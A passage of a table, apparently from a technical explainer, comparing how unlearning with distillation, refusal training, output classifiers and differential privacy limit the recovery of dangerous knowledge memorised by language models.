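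| Unlearning, then distillation | Makes the knowledge harder to recover, but costs much more compute | Helps only if the unlearning step reached it | Makes the fact harder to recover if the examples cover it |
| Refusal training | Blocks requests the model recognizes as harmful, but leaves the knowledge in place | Same as for a known document, unless the danger itself is unfamiliar | Same, however many documents state the fact |
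| Classifiers on a company-served model | Block recognizable requests and answers, and the company can update them | Same as for a known document, unless they share the filter's blind spots | Same, however many documents state the fact |
| Differential privacy | Limits the influence of each sequence | Gives the same limit as for a known document | Formal limit weakens exponentially with each extra sequence |
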